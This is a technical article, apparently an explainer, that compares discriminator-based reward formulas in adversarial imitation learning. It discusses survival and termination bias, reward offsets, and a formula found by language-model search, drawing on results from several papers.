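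A weak discriminator can still help if it learns slowly, because the policy can pick up some of the expert's behaviour before the penalties for everything else become severe. Orsini and colleagues found that the best learning rate for the discriminator could be roughly 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's, and that explicit regularisation, meaning any technique that keeps the discriminator from fitting its training data too sharply, mattered only in the harder environments. They measured performance, not the mean reward, so their results are consistent with a delayed drift but don't demonstrate one.

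The two driving papers use a more targeted method. During training, the policy adds random variation to its actions to explore, and the discriminator can recognise the policy by that variation alone. Konstantinidis and colleagues therefore add noise of the same size to the expert's actions before showing them to the discriminator. This removes a difference unrelated to driving skill. Without the added noise, a policy that drove like a human on average would keep earning negative rewards for as long as it explored.

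Starting from a policy that already imitates the expert, such as one trained by behavioural cloning, should remove the novice problem, because the divergence is then small from the beginning. Orsini and colleagues tried this, and the cloned policy usually got worse very quickly. They attribute this to the first updates, which relied on a discriminator and a value network that were still random. The overall gain was very small in most environments. Training those two networks on the cloned policy's behaviour before changing the policy might prevent the early decline.

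### Errors at the match

The identity holds when the discriminator is ideal and compares the expert with the current policy. If either condition fails, even a perfect imitator may receive a nonzero reward, positive or negative.

The neutral reward can be positive even for a perfect imitator if the discriminator learns from a replay buffer, as in DAC. Suppose half of the buffer consists of old, bad steps and the other half comes from a policy that now matches the expert. Each of the expert's state-action pairs is then twice as common in the demonstrations as in the buffer, so its ideal logit is log 2. The perfect imitator therefore earns about 0.693 at every step, the same survival bonus that the positive reward would give it without the old data. The bonus shrinks only as newer experience dilutes the old. Orsini and colleagues found that in most environments the learning agent did better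 when it never deleted old experience. If the discriminator draws on the same buffer, that choice prolongs the bonus.

Overfitting has the opposite effect. A flexible discriminator can memorise the demonstrations and classify everything else as non-expert, including correct behaviour missing from the demonstrations. If D is 0.3 for such steps, a perfect imitator earns −0.85 on each and has an incentive to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues note that a discriminator trained on old experience overfits easily, and they add a gradient penalty, which limits how steeply its output can change between similar inputs. The penalty was meant to stabilise training, but it should also keep the reward closer to zero when the policy matches the expert.

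### Is "unbiased" the right word?

Jena and colleagues introduce neutral rewards by writing that they "can be unbiased" and can "potentially" overcome termination bias, but in their conclusion they say they have shown real-valued reward functions to be unbiased. Their proofs support the earlier, more cautious claim.

The definition of "neutral" is also too loose to support the stronger claim. The driving model's reward, which is the logit plus 5, counts as neutral because it can take any real value. Yet it gives the agent 5 per step at D = 0.5, about seven times as much as the positive reward does. The logit is useful because it is zero when the discriminator can't separate the policy from the expert, and the ability to take both signs doesn't guarantee that.

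The neutral reward removes the permanent bias of the other two formulas, which would push even a perfect imitator away from the expert's behaviour, but it is not unbiased over a whole training run. It still has a termination bias, which is strongest when the policy is poor and fades as the policy improves, provided that the policy doesn't first settle on ending episodes early. In a task with an easy exit near the start, a practitioner should expect this bias and monitor the mean reward for it. A mean near zero doesn't prove that the bias has gone, because it can result from either a policy that matches the expert or a discriminator that has learned nothing. Training a fresh discriminator on the current policy's data would distinguish the two cases.

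## Do experiments favour neutral rewards?

The neutral reward did best in small grid worlds where the agent had a task to finish. It failed completely in one study on simulated robots that had to avoid falling. In a much larger study, it came first on the same kind of robots, but with a learned reward for the absorbing state. Most of the disagreement arises because ending early means success in some tasks and failure in others.

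### The grid-world experiment

In 2020, Jena and colleagues tested the neutral reward on five tasks from MiniGrid, a package of small grid worlds in which an agent moves from cell to cell, picks up objects and opens doors. Apart from a time limit, these events end an episode:

| Task | What the agent should do | What ends the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Walk from a random cell to the goal | Reaching the goal |
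| DoorKey | Pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to the goal | Reaching the goal |
| GoToDoor | Open the red door, one of four | Opening any door |
| RedBlueDoors | Open the red door, then the blue one | Opening the blue door, even if the red one is still shut |
| DistShift | Cross a room with lava near the walls | Reaching the goal or touching the lava |

The researchers disabled MiniGrid's "Done" action so that the agent could not use it to end an episode. An early ending always means success in Empty and DoorKey, but it can also mean failure in the other three tasks.

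The expert was an agent trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. This agent supplied 1,000 recorded episodes of about ten steps each. The positions and colours of objects changed between episodes, so the imitators had to recognise a red door rather than memorise its position.

The imitators also used PPO. The researchers trained each method three times with different random seeds and ran each trained policy for 20 test episodes, which gives 60 episodes for every success rate in this table:

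| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Positive, D fixed at 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative, D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

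The clearest result is that agents trained with the positive reward almost never finished a task. They did about as badly with a trained discriminator as with a constant reward.

The rows with D fixed at 0.5 also show how much the other scores depend on the demonstrations. In Empty, an agent trained with a constant negative reward solved every test episode without demonstrations, so the perfect scores there are not evidence of imitation. In RedBlueDoors, the constant negative reward never produced a success, because an agent can end the episode early by going straight to the blue door. The 0.83 and 0.91 that the negative and neutral rewards achieved in this task must therefore come almost entirely from the demonstrations.

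For the constant negative reward in GoToDoor, the paper's table gives 0.38, but its text gives 0.25 and explains this as the chance that the nearest of the four doors is red. The figures may differ because the text refers to a plot of training and the table to tests of the learned policies. Both are far below the neutral reward's 0.97.

### How large is the neutral reward's lead?

The neutral reward did only slightly better than the negative reward. Out of 60 episodes, it produced about two more successes in GoToDoor, five more in RedBlueDoors and seven more in DistShift. Only the DistShift gap is hard to attribute to chance, and it is borderline, since a gap that large would appear about one time in twenty if the two rewards were equally good.

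Combining the three tasks makes the case somewhat stronger. The neutral reward failed in about 9 of 180 episodes and the negative reward in about 23, a gap that would arise by chance only once or twice in a hundred times. But this calculation treats the episodes as independent, and each group of 20 comes from a single trained policy, so one unlucky training run could account for much of the gap. The paper's ± values can't rule this out, because they measure the spread between episodes, not between training runs.

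Jena and colleagues write that the negative reward "fails to learn the task" when there are several kinds of ending, but it succeeded in 83% to 93% of episodes in those tasks. The short episodes may explain this success. As in the example of the corridor's stairs, a bad exit brings a larger total penalty than ten steps of correct behaviour if the discriminator gives it a probability below about one in a thousand of coming from the expert, and a well-trained discriminator might do so. In a task of several hundred steps, no realistic discriminator could make the penalty for a bad exit larger than the total for correct behaviour. The grid worlds are therefore a mild test of termination bias, and the neutral reward might have a larger lead in longer tasks.

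The lead over DAC is much larger, especially in GoToDoor, where DAC's success rate of 0.26 is about what an agent would get by opening a door at random. We would expect this if the shared absorbing state made all four doors look equally good. But DAC also reached only 0.83 in DoorKey, where the goal is the only ending, so DAC could not have confused it with another. Something else, probably slow learning, must have limited DAC there, and it may have lowered the other scores too.

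The DAC in this table is also Jena and colleagues' own version, which learns only from fresh experience, and they don't state which formula it used to turn D into a reward. Their version did worse than the neutral reward on these tasks, but the comparison can't show that a learned absorbing reward is the worse remedy.

### Eight reward formulas on simulated robots

All five grid worlds are goal tasks, so they can't show how well the neutral reward works when the agent has to survive. Wang and Li, who considered the earlier evidence for unbiased rewards one-sided, filled this gap a year later. They compared eight reward formulas (the positive, negative and neutral rewards and five other functions of D) on six standard control tasks.

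In the main comparison, the agents learned with PPO from five expert episodes, and each score is based on five training runs. A score of 1 means the agent performed as well as the expert, and a score near 0 means it learned nothing useful.

| Reward | Range | HalfCheetah | Reacher | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 to ∞ | 1.101 | 0.913 | 1.101 | 1.007 | 1.069 | 0.966 |
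| D | 0 to 1 | 1.099 | 0.924 | 1.106 | 1.007 | 1.080 | 0.895 |
| D² | 0 to 1 | 1.097 | 0.921 | 1.106 | 1.006 | 1.072 | 0.944 |
| √D | 0 to 1 | 1.102 | 0.910 | 1.077 | 1.005 | 1.017 | 0.959 |
| e^D | 1 to 2.72 | 1.107 | 0.913 | −0.008 | 0.562 | 0.243 | 0.698 |
| Neutral | −∞ to ∞ | 1.105 | 0.912 | 0.014 | −0.004 | −0.001 | 0.324 |
| Negative | −∞ to 0 | 1.104 | 0.887 | 0.014 | −0.004 | −0.001 | 0.020 |
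| −1/D | −∞ to −1 | 1.085 | 0.906 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.398 |

The choice of reward formula made little difference on HalfCheetah, where the best and worst scores differed by 0.022, or on Reacher, where they differed by 0.037. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, the neutral reward scored about zero while the positive reward matched the expert.

The software's rules for ending an episode explain this division. According to *Half Cheetah*, a page in the documentation of Gymnasium, the library that now maintains these tasks, the half-cheetah "never terminates". Each episode stops after 1,000 steps, and an older edition of the page gives the same limit for the version that Wang and Li used. Gymnasium's *Reacher* describes episodes of 50 steps that also never terminate early. The older Reacher page lists one exception, when a number in the state is no longer finite, which would mean that the simulation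 had broken down.

Hopper, Walker2d and Ant are different, because their episodes normally end early after a failure.

Nothing the agent does can end an episode early in the half-cheetah or Reacher tasks, so they cannot reveal a survival bias or a termination bias. Jena and colleagues were therefore wrong to group them with Hopper as survival tasks.

Wang and Li repeated the experiment with 1, 10 and 20 expert episodes, and the neutral reward failed on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d every time. With one episode, it also fell below 60% on Reacher, where the negative reward fell to about 50%. The positive formulas also did worse on Reacher with fewer demonstrations, so the near-tie in the table may depend on having a reasonable amount of expert data.

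The neutral and negative rewards have identical scores on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d to three decimal places. This would make sense if both had taught the robot to fall immediately. The neutral reward drifts below zero early in training, and a robot that loses reward at every step loses less by ending the episode early. Konstantinidis and colleagues also had to counter this drift in their driving simulator. But Wang and Li don't report the mean reward or the episode length, so this explanation is an inference.

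Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper with a constant positive reward and no demonstrations, and it reached about a third of the expert's score. In Wang and Li's setup, the agent trained with the neutral reward scored nothing, even though it had demonstrations.

### A positive reward can also fail

The reward e^D failed on the survival task Ant and did poorly on two others, Hopper and Walker2d, even though it gives the agent at least 1 per step. The sign of the reward is therefore not all that matters. Wang and Li suspect that early learning suffers when the agent receives a substantial reward for steps that look nothing like the expert's.

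Comparing e^D with the plain reward D supports them. Under D, a robot that stays up without resembling the expert at all earns nothing, while a perfect imitator earns 0.5 per step. Under e^D, the first robot earns 1 per step and the second earns 1.65. The imitator still earns more, but most of its reward comes from staying up, so e^D is much closer than D to a constant reward. The four formulas that succeeded everywhere all fall to zero when the discriminator gives a step no chance of being the expert's. They never give the robot a reason to fall, and they give it little reward for merely standing.

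Wang and Li conclude that survival bias may be less widespread than people think and that termination bias, which they call penalty bias, is much more common. The six tasks can't support the claim about survival bias. In two of them, the agent can't change the length of the episode. In Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, staying in the episode is part of doing well, so survival bias encourages the right behaviour.

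BipedalWalker looks like an exception because its episodes can end in success. According to Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker*, an episode ends when the robot's body touches the ground or the robot walks past the far end of the terrain. Survival bias should therefore discourage the robot from finishing. But the task awards points for moving forward, more than 300 in all by the far end, so a robot that walked almost the whole way and then stalled would still get nearly the full score. We therefore can't tell from the positive reward's score of 0.966 whether the robot finished.

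### A much larger comparison

Orsini and colleagues tested the reward formulas on ten tasks. In five, a robot walks or runs. In the other five, a simulated robot hand turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. The door and hammer tasks each count twice because they have separate human and machine demonstrations.

Their main experiment trained more than 250,000 agents, each with random values for 43 settings, including the reward formula and whether to use a learned absorbing reward. There were three formulas, each tried with and without the absorbing reward, so every task had about 4,200 agents per combination, compared with three in Jena and colleagues' experiments and five in Wang and Li's.

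They scored each agent by its average performance over the whole of training, which favoured fast learners. For each formula they then took the 95th percentile of these scores, roughly what a researcher could expect from the best of 13 random combinations of the other settings. Wang and Li tried each formula with only one fixed set of settings, which may have suited some formulas better than others.

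Orsini and colleagues report the comparison in bar charts and rankings, without a table of scores for each formula. Without a learned reward for the absorbing state, the positive reward clearly did best on the five survival tasks described earlier, and the negative reward was often the worst. With a learned reward, the positive reward lost its lead. The neutral reward did best on every task with machine-generated demonstrations, and the negative reward was only marginally behind. The positive reward fell behind on Humanoid and the pen task, even though both are survival tasks.

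This is the best evidence that the positive reward succeeds on such tasks largely because of survival bias. The formula and the robots stayed the same, and the advantage depended on how the code treated the end of an episode. The result also supports combining the neutral reward with a learned absorbing reward, as the original DAC does.

The researchers also trained agents using the best value for each setting together, including the neutral reward, the learned absorbing reward and SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that reuses old experience. These agents performed very well on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the three robots on which Wang and Li's neutral reward had scored zero.

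Ghasemipour and colleagues proposed a fourth formula, which multiplies the logit by its own exponential and changes the sign. It did much worse than the others in a preliminary experiment, so Orsini and colleagues left it out of the main one. They suspect that the exponential makes some rewards far too large. Limiting the size of the rewards helped.

### Human demonstrations change the ranking

With human demonstrations, the positive reward did best. Survival bias can't explain this, because the agents' episodes in the door and hammer tasks always last 200 steps.

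The people who recorded the demonstrations decided when to stop, and some took more than 200 steps. They may also have paused to think, which would make doing nothing look like a common expert action. An agent with a fixed episode length may be unable to reproduce their pattern of state visits exactly.

Orsini and colleagues suggest that the neutral reward is too harsh in this situation. With an ideal discriminator, it minimises a divergence that becomes infinite if the policy visits even one state that the expert never visits. The positive reward minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. For a single step with D = 0.001, the neutral reward is −6.9 and the positive reward is 0.001, so an agent that can't avoid such steps loses far more under the neutral reward.

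They did not test this explanation, and two tasks are little evidence for a general rule. The result still matters for anyone who works with recordings of people, because it means a fixed episode length doesn't make the three formulas interchangeable. A fixed length removes the incentive to prolong or end the episode, but the formulas can still differ in how they treat an imperfect match.

### What an early ending means in each task

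Sorting the results by the meaning of an early ending removes most of the apparent contradictions:

| Early ending | Tasks | Reward that did best |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible, machine demonstrations | HalfCheetah, Reacher | All eight formulas about equal |
| Impossible, human demonstrations | Door, hammer | Positive |
| Always a failure | Ant, Hopper, Walker2d, Humanoid, pen | Positive if the reward after the end is zero, neutral if the agent learns it |
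| Always a success | Empty, DoorKey | Neutral and negative equal |
| Success or failure | GoToDoor, RedBlueDoors, DistShift | Neutral, slightly ahead of negative |
| Success or failure | BipedalWalker | Positive with PPO; neutral also succeeds with TD3 |

Each paper's preferred reward performed best on tasks that suited it. Jena and colleagues included no task in which the goal is to stay alive, and Wang and Li included none in which staying too long lowers the score by much.

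The early drift of the neutral reward may explain both PPO results. An agent that loses reward at every step learns to end the episode quickly. In Empty and DoorKey, it can do this only by reaching the goal, so the drift helps. In GoToDoor, opening any of the four doors ends the episode and only the red one is correct, but an agent that keeps opening doors will regularly open the red one and learn that the discriminator scores it highly. In Hopper, the agent ends the episode by falling, so it learns very little about hopping.

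None of these studies tested the drift explanation directly. HalfCheetah and Hopper differ in more than their rules for ending an episode, so comparing them isn't a controlled experiment. A cleaner test would change only the rule for the same robot. Newer versions of Hopper and Walker2d have a setting that lets an episode continue after a fall, but the version Wang and Li used lacked it.

The closest existing evidence, the imitation library's benchmark on fixed-length tasks, is mixed. AIRL, which uses the neutral formula, matched the expert on only one of the three robots, although this may be due to its special discriminator rather than the reward formula.

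### Does the learning algorithm matter?

The choice of algorithm changed the result on BipedalWalker. With PPO, agents trained on the neutral reward averaged 0.324, and their scores varied widely between runs. With TD3, the algorithm that DAC uses, they imitated the expert very well. Wang and Li found the same difference between PPO and TD3 when they switched the discriminator to a loss based on the Wasserstein distance between the expert's behaviour and the agent's.

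A plausible reason is that TD3 keeps old experience. Once a PPO agent starts falling immediately, it trains only on more falls, whereas a TD3 agent can still learn from earlier episodes in which it stayed up longer. If the discriminator also trains on those old episodes, the neutral reward can become positive for a policy that has improved since then, as it can in DAC.

Wang and Li did not test this idea, and their two setups differed in other ways. The PPO networks had 64 units per layer, the TD3 networks had 256, and the researchers used different code for each algorithm. TD3 also was not better with every reward, since the PPO agents had some success with −1/D and the TD3 agents failed. The negative reward failed with both algorithms.

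Wang and Li ran the TD3 experiments on all six tasks but show results only for BipedalWalker, which they consider representative. It represents Hopper poorly, because BipedalWalker episodes can end in success, unlike Hopper episodes. Orsini and colleagues' results suggest that changing the algorithm would not be enough on Hopper. Every agent in their main experiment used an algorithm that reuses old experience, yet the positive reward still did best on the survival tasks unless the agents also learned a reward for the absorbing state.

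## Can the reward be shifted or reshaped instead?

Adding a constant to the neutral reward can stop an agent from ending episodes early. The constant rewards the agent for surviving, so this method suits tasks in which every early ending is a failure. Changing the reward's shape can reduce the reward for poor imitation, but a reward that is never negative still favours longer episodes. The most successful new shape, which a language model helped to find in 2025, is never negative. Its original tests covered only tasks in which survival is the right goal or the agent can't change the episode's length.

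### Fixed and adaptive offsets

In February 2025, Konstantinidis and colleagues added 5 to the neutral reward at every step because their simulated vehicles were leaving the track immediately. In December, they noted that this fix weakens as the discriminator gets better at recognising simulated driving, because the neutral reward falls and offsets more of the 5, leaving the vehicles less incentive to stay on the track.

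Suppose one discriminator gives the policy's steps an average logit of −2, and a stronger one gives them −6. (These two averages are invented, but the 50-step simulations and γ = 0.95 come from the paper.)

| | Weaker discriminator | Stronger discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Mean logit | −2 | −6 |
| Mean reward with a fixed offset of 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Return from staying for 50 steps | 55.4 | −18.5 |
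| Return from leaving after one step | 3 | −1 |

A vehicle should stay on the road with the weaker discriminator but again leave the road at once with the stronger one. A researcher comparing the two might see more crashes with the stronger discriminator and wrongly blame its design.

The December paper therefore recalculates the offset in each epoch, meaning each round of simulation and training:

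offset = target mean reward − current mean logit.

With a target of 9, the offset is 11 for the weaker discriminator and 15 for the stronger one. An agent that stays for 50 steps then gets a return of about 166 with either discriminator, and an agent that leaves after one step gets 9.

Fixing the mean reward doesn't fully separate the incentive to survive from the discriminator's strength, because a stronger discriminator also spreads the rewards further apart. Suppose the mean is 9 per step, and a realistic step earns 2 more than an unrealistic one under the weak discriminator and 6 more under the strong one. Under the weak discriminator, surviving an extra step then earns on average 4.5 times as much as replacing an unrealistic step with a realistic one, compared with 1.5 times under the strong one.

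### Fewer collisions, but not always more realism

The researchers tried both offsets on GraphAIRL, an older driving model that had used the fixed offset of 5. They trained it on two sets of drone recordings, INTERACTION and DeepScenario. The position error is the distance between the simulated road user and the real one after ten seconds. Each figure is an average over seven training runs.

| Test data | Offset | Vehicle collisions | Vehicles off the track | Position error |
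|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScenario | Fixed | 1.09% | 0.70% | 7.86 m |
| DeepScenario | Adaptive | 0.67% | 0.61% | 7.79 m |
| INTERACTION | Fixed | 1.38% | 0.36% | 8.51 m |
| INTERACTION | Adaptive | 0.70% | 0.30% | 9.05 m |
| INTERACTION, after training on DeepScenario | Fixed | 5.54% | 4.12% | 16.05 m |
| INTERACTION, after training on DeepScenario | Adaptive | 3.24% | 3.89% | 14.44 m |

The adaptive offset reduced collisions in all three tests. Position error barely changed on DeepScenario but grew by about half a metre on INTERACTION. Relative to the variation between runs, that increase is about as large as the fall in DeepScenario collisions, so it would be inconsistent to accept one and dismiss the other as noise.

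The comparison also can't show that adapting the offset caused the improvement. The target mean reward in the adaptive runs was 9 on DeepScenario and 33 on INTERACTION. With the fixed offset, the mean reward stayed below 5 whenever the mean logit was negative. The adaptive agents therefore received a much larger survival bonus, and a larger fixed offset might have had the same effect.

To choose the targets, the researchers tried 20 values from 1 to 39 on each dataset, with five training runs per value. Higher targets generally led to fewer collisions and fewer vehicles off the track, with the largest gains at the low end of the range. The position error fell and then rose as the target increased, and on DeepScenario it was lowest at a target of 9. The best target differed almost fourfold between the two sets of driving data, and finding it took 100 training runs per dataset. The target will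 probably need to be tuned again for new data.

### Does an offset leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A positive constant added to the reward at every step favours longer episodes, so it can change the optimal policy when a collision ends the episode. Konstantinidis and colleagues write that such a constant encourages survival "without altering the policy's optimal behavior" with respect to the discriminator, but this can't be true in general.

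The claim holds among policies that always last all 50 steps. Real collisions are rare (0.16% of the vehicles in the DeepScenario recordings hit another vehicle), so the constant may do little harm in ordinary driving.

It matters more when realistic behaviour ends the episode. In the February simulator, a vehicle also disappears when it reaches the end of its route. Suppose a perfect imitator arrives after 30 steps. Its logit is zero throughout, so with an offset of 5 and γ = 0.95 it earns 78.5. If it dawdles and is still on the road after 50 steps, it collects the offset for longer. Dawdling pays as long as its average logit stays above −0.75, which corresponds to a D of about 0.32. With an offset of 33, dawdling would pay down to an average logit of −4.9, where D is about 0.007. The vehicle could drive in a way that the discriminator almost never mistakes for human and still come out ahead.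 (No one has reported this behaviour; it follows from the return formula.)

The results for different targets also count against the claim. Konstantinidis and colleagues attribute the rising position error at high targets to a shift in priority from realism to robustness. If the offset left the best behaviour unchanged, this trade-off could arise only as a side effect of imperfect training.

An adaptive offset doesn't fade as the policy improves, either. When the policy matches the data, the mean logit is zero and the offset equals the target. A perfect imitator on INTERACTION would receive a reward of 33 per step, about 48 times the 0.693 it would receive under the positive reward.

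The December paper calls its offset a form of reward shaping. In the strict sense that Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, shaping does not change the ranking of policies. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) proves that shaping in this sense preserves the difference in value between any two policies. It bases a pretraining method on this result, since any shaped version of the true reward is sufficient for comparing policies.

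An offset would meet the strict definition only if the vehicle kept receiving it after the episode ended. For an offset of 33 and γ = 0.95, a vehicle that crashed would have to receive 660 on its last step. That would restore the original incentive to leave the road. The offset therefore works by changing the best behaviour.

With the adaptive offset, GraphAIRL's vehicles left the track in 0.30% of cases, which is better than faithful imitation would achieve. In the INTERACTION recordings, 0.51% of vehicles leave the track, mostly because of annotation errors.

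### From a divergence to a reward formula

An offset moves the whole reward up or down. The other option is to change the formula for how the reward rises with D, and Ghasemipour and colleagues showed how to derive such formulas from divergences between the expert's and the policy's occupancy measures.

Write u for the ratio ρ_E / ρ_π, whose logarithm is the ideal logit. Many divergences have the form

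Σ ρ_π f(u),

where f is a convex function, one that never curves downwards, with f(1) = 0. The sum is the average of f(u) over the policy's own visits. An agent that receives −f(u) at each step therefore has a mean reward equal to minus the divergence. With f(u) = −log u, the divergence is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence and the reward is log u, the neutral reward.

Any reward derived in this way is zero when the policy matches the expert, and its average is never positive because a divergence is never negative. The early drift towards quitting is therefore not specific to the logit reward.

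A second derivation, borrowed from generative adversarial networks, uses the slope of f instead of f. Chirra and colleagues used it to derive rewards for several divergences that earlier comparisons had left out. The table gives the usual formulas, with additive constants dropped from the first two.

| Divergence | Reward | Range | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Kullback–Leibler | log u (neutral) | any value | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
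| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + u) (positive) | above 0 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Unnamed | −log(1 + 1/u) (negative) | below 0 | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Forward Kullback–Leibler | −u log u | up to 0.37 | 0.24 | 0 | −19.78 |
| Squared Hellinger | √u − 1 | −1 and above | −0.67 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Pearson χ² | 2(1 − 1/u) | below 2 | −16.00 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Total variation | ½ if u > 1, −½ if u < 1 | −½ to ½ | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

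The forward Kullback–Leibler reward seems backwards because it is positive for steps the agent takes somewhat more often than the expert and heavily negative for steps the expert takes much more often. Ghasemipour and colleagues, who proposed it, describe the policy as covering the expert's behaviour from the outside in. In their tests, it did about as well as AIRL. With four demonstrations, it scored 6,607 on Ant and 3,379 on Hopper, compared with AIRL's 6,024 and 3,393. But they tuned each method separately for every task and number of demonstrations, and they found that good settings were harder to find for this reward. That may explain why it did so badly when Orsini and colleagues drew the settings at random.

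### The constants that researchers drop

For the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the first derivation gives log u and the second gives log u − 1. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the second derivation gives log((1 + u)/2), which is the positive reward minus log 2. Researchers usually drop the −1 and the −log 2 because constants don't affect which policy is best.

According to Ghasemipour and colleagues, this is allowed only if every episode has the same length or every step has the same fixed chance of ending the episode, so that the agent can't influence the length. If it could, keeping the −1 would add a termination bias that does not follow from the divergence.

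Dropping log 2 has the opposite effect. It raises the reward by 0.693 at every step, which is exactly what a perfect imitator receives under the positive reward. In this sense, GAIL's lasting survival bonus comes from leaving out a constant that made no difference to the derivation.

With the constant kept, the Jensen–Shannon reward would be zero at D = 0.5 and never fall below −0.693. None of the comparisons described so far tested this version. The reward would penalise a beginner far less than the neutral reward does. Suppose D is 0.01 for every wrong step and 0.99 for every expert step, and a beginner needs ten wrong steps to reach a five-step expert path. Without discounting, carrying on earns about 12.7 under this version, while quitting after one wrong step earns −0.68. Under the neutral reward, carrying on earns −23 and quitting earns −4.6.

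A shape that penalizes beginners' mistakes less also penalizes deliberate mistakes less, so loops become attractive again. The agent loses 0.68 for a wrong step and gains 3.91 for the expert step that undoes it, so it benefits from going back and forth. The neutral reward avoids this because its penalty for the wrong step is as large as its reward for the right one.

For the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, the second derivation gives u itself as the reward. The average of u over the policy's visits is Σ ρ_π (ρ_E / ρ_π), which equals 1 for any policy that goes everywhere the expert goes. Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that this average gives the policy no signal to learn from, and they used −u log u instead. If episodes could vary in length, the return under u would depend only on how long they last.

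### A formula found by search

Chirra and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write candidate reward formulas as short pieces of code, without requiring that the reward come from a divergence. They kept the formulas that trained the best imitators.

The search began with the positive, negative and neutral rewards and −u log u. In each generation, the program drew 20 pairs of formulas from the current population. It showed the language model each pair with its scores and asked for a new formula that might do better. It then trained agents on each new formula and kept the best ten formulas for the next generation. Ten generations produced 200 candidates in about three hours.

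The score measured similarity to the demonstrations, not success at the task. It was the Wasserstein distance between the agent's state-action pairs and the expert's, which is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. The experiments used only one MinAtar game, SpaceInvaders.

The winning formula, with x as the logit, was

0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1).

The sigmoid of the logit is D, so the formula can be written as D³ / (D² + (1 − D)²). It rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1 and equals 0.25 at D = 0.5. The resulting algorithm is called Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL). On SpaceInvaders, DAIL cut the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the score by 12.5% compared with the positive reward, the best of the four starting formulas.

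They then tested DAIL on two other MinAtar games and on five robots in Brax, a physics simulator. Every agent learned with PPO from ten demonstrations, and the results are averages over 16 training runs. On the MinAtar games, DAIL clearly beat all four starting formulas. On the robots, its mean score was significantly higher than all four, but its median was slightly below the neutral reward's.

The neutral reward's results support the account of early drift. It did slightly better than the positive reward on the robots, whose episodes always lasted 1,000 steps. On the MinAtar games, where episodes could end early, both the neutral and negative rewards did poorly. Chirra and colleagues suggest that both formulas gave mostly negative rewards, so the agents learned to end their episodes.

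Their tests of three further divergences show a sharper split. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches the expert:

| Task | Episode length | DAIL | Squared Hellinger | Pearson χ² | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Varies | 0.66 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Breakout | Varies | 1.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Ant | Fixed | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| HalfCheetah | Fixed | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
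| Hopper | Fixed | 1.65 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 1.59 |
| Reacher | Fixed | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Walker2d | Fixed | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

All three divergence rewards can be negative, and they failed completely on both games, where episode lengths vary. They mostly worked on the five robots, where episode lengths are fixed, and the squared Hellinger reward had a slightly higher average there than DAIL (1.02 versus 1.00). The games and robots differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled test of episode length, but early termination is a simple explanation for why the same reward could work on the robots and fail on the games.

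### How robust is the advantage?

DAIL's lead over GAIL depends on how the discriminator is regularised. Chirra and colleagues compared the two on the three MinAtar games under five regimes:

| Regularisation | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay (penalises large weights) | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus (discourages confident outputs) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation (limits the size of each layer's effect) | 0.80 | 0.32 |
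| Gradient penalty (limits the slope of the output) | 0.85 | 0.73 |

DAIL had the best average score in three of the five regularisation regimes. The averages include SpaceInvaders, the game used to select DAIL's formula, but leaving it out doesn't change the count. The largest gap was under spectral normalisation, where GAIL's score collapsed. On Asterix, GAIL scored higher in three of the five regimes, including 1.18 to 0.88 with no regularisation. DAIL's reward therefore looks like a good default for these games, though not better in every case.

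The formula also has no theoretical guarantee, because it doesn't correspond to a valid divergence. For example, suppose a policy spends a third of its time on steps the expert never takes and divides the rest among the expert's steps in the right proportions. With an ideal discriminator, u is 1.5 on the expert's steps, and the policy's mean reward is 0.277. A perfect imitator's mean reward is lower, at 0.25, which can't happen with a valid divergence.

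This may not harm training. The discriminator is frozen while the policy updates, and during that update the wasted steps earn nothing and the expert's steps earn 0.415, so the agent still has an incentive to stop wasting time. But a rising mean reward under DAIL does not indicate better imitation.

### Why might the S-shape help?

Chirra and colleagues give two reasons. The reward is bounded, which can stabilise reinforcement learning, and it filters out poor behaviour. On SpaceInvaders, most of the agent's steps had a logit between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching to about −2 that the researchers associate with near-random play. DAIL's reward is almost zero in that tail, but the positive reward is still noticeable there, which they think makes the learning signal noisy.

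The evidence favours the second reason. When they split the formula into its two factors and tried each alone on SpaceInvaders, the product did best, 0.5 · (tanh(x) + 1) came second, and the plain sigmoid came last. All three lie between 0 and 1, so boundedness can't explain the ranking. Orsini and colleagues had also tried cutting off large rewards, which helped only the forward Kullback–Leibler reward and, slightly, the positive reward.

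The ranking also fits an explanation based on episode length, which Chirra and colleagues don't discuss. At D = 0.1, an agent earns this share of what a perfect imitator earns per step:

- plain sigmoid: 20%
- positive reward: 15%
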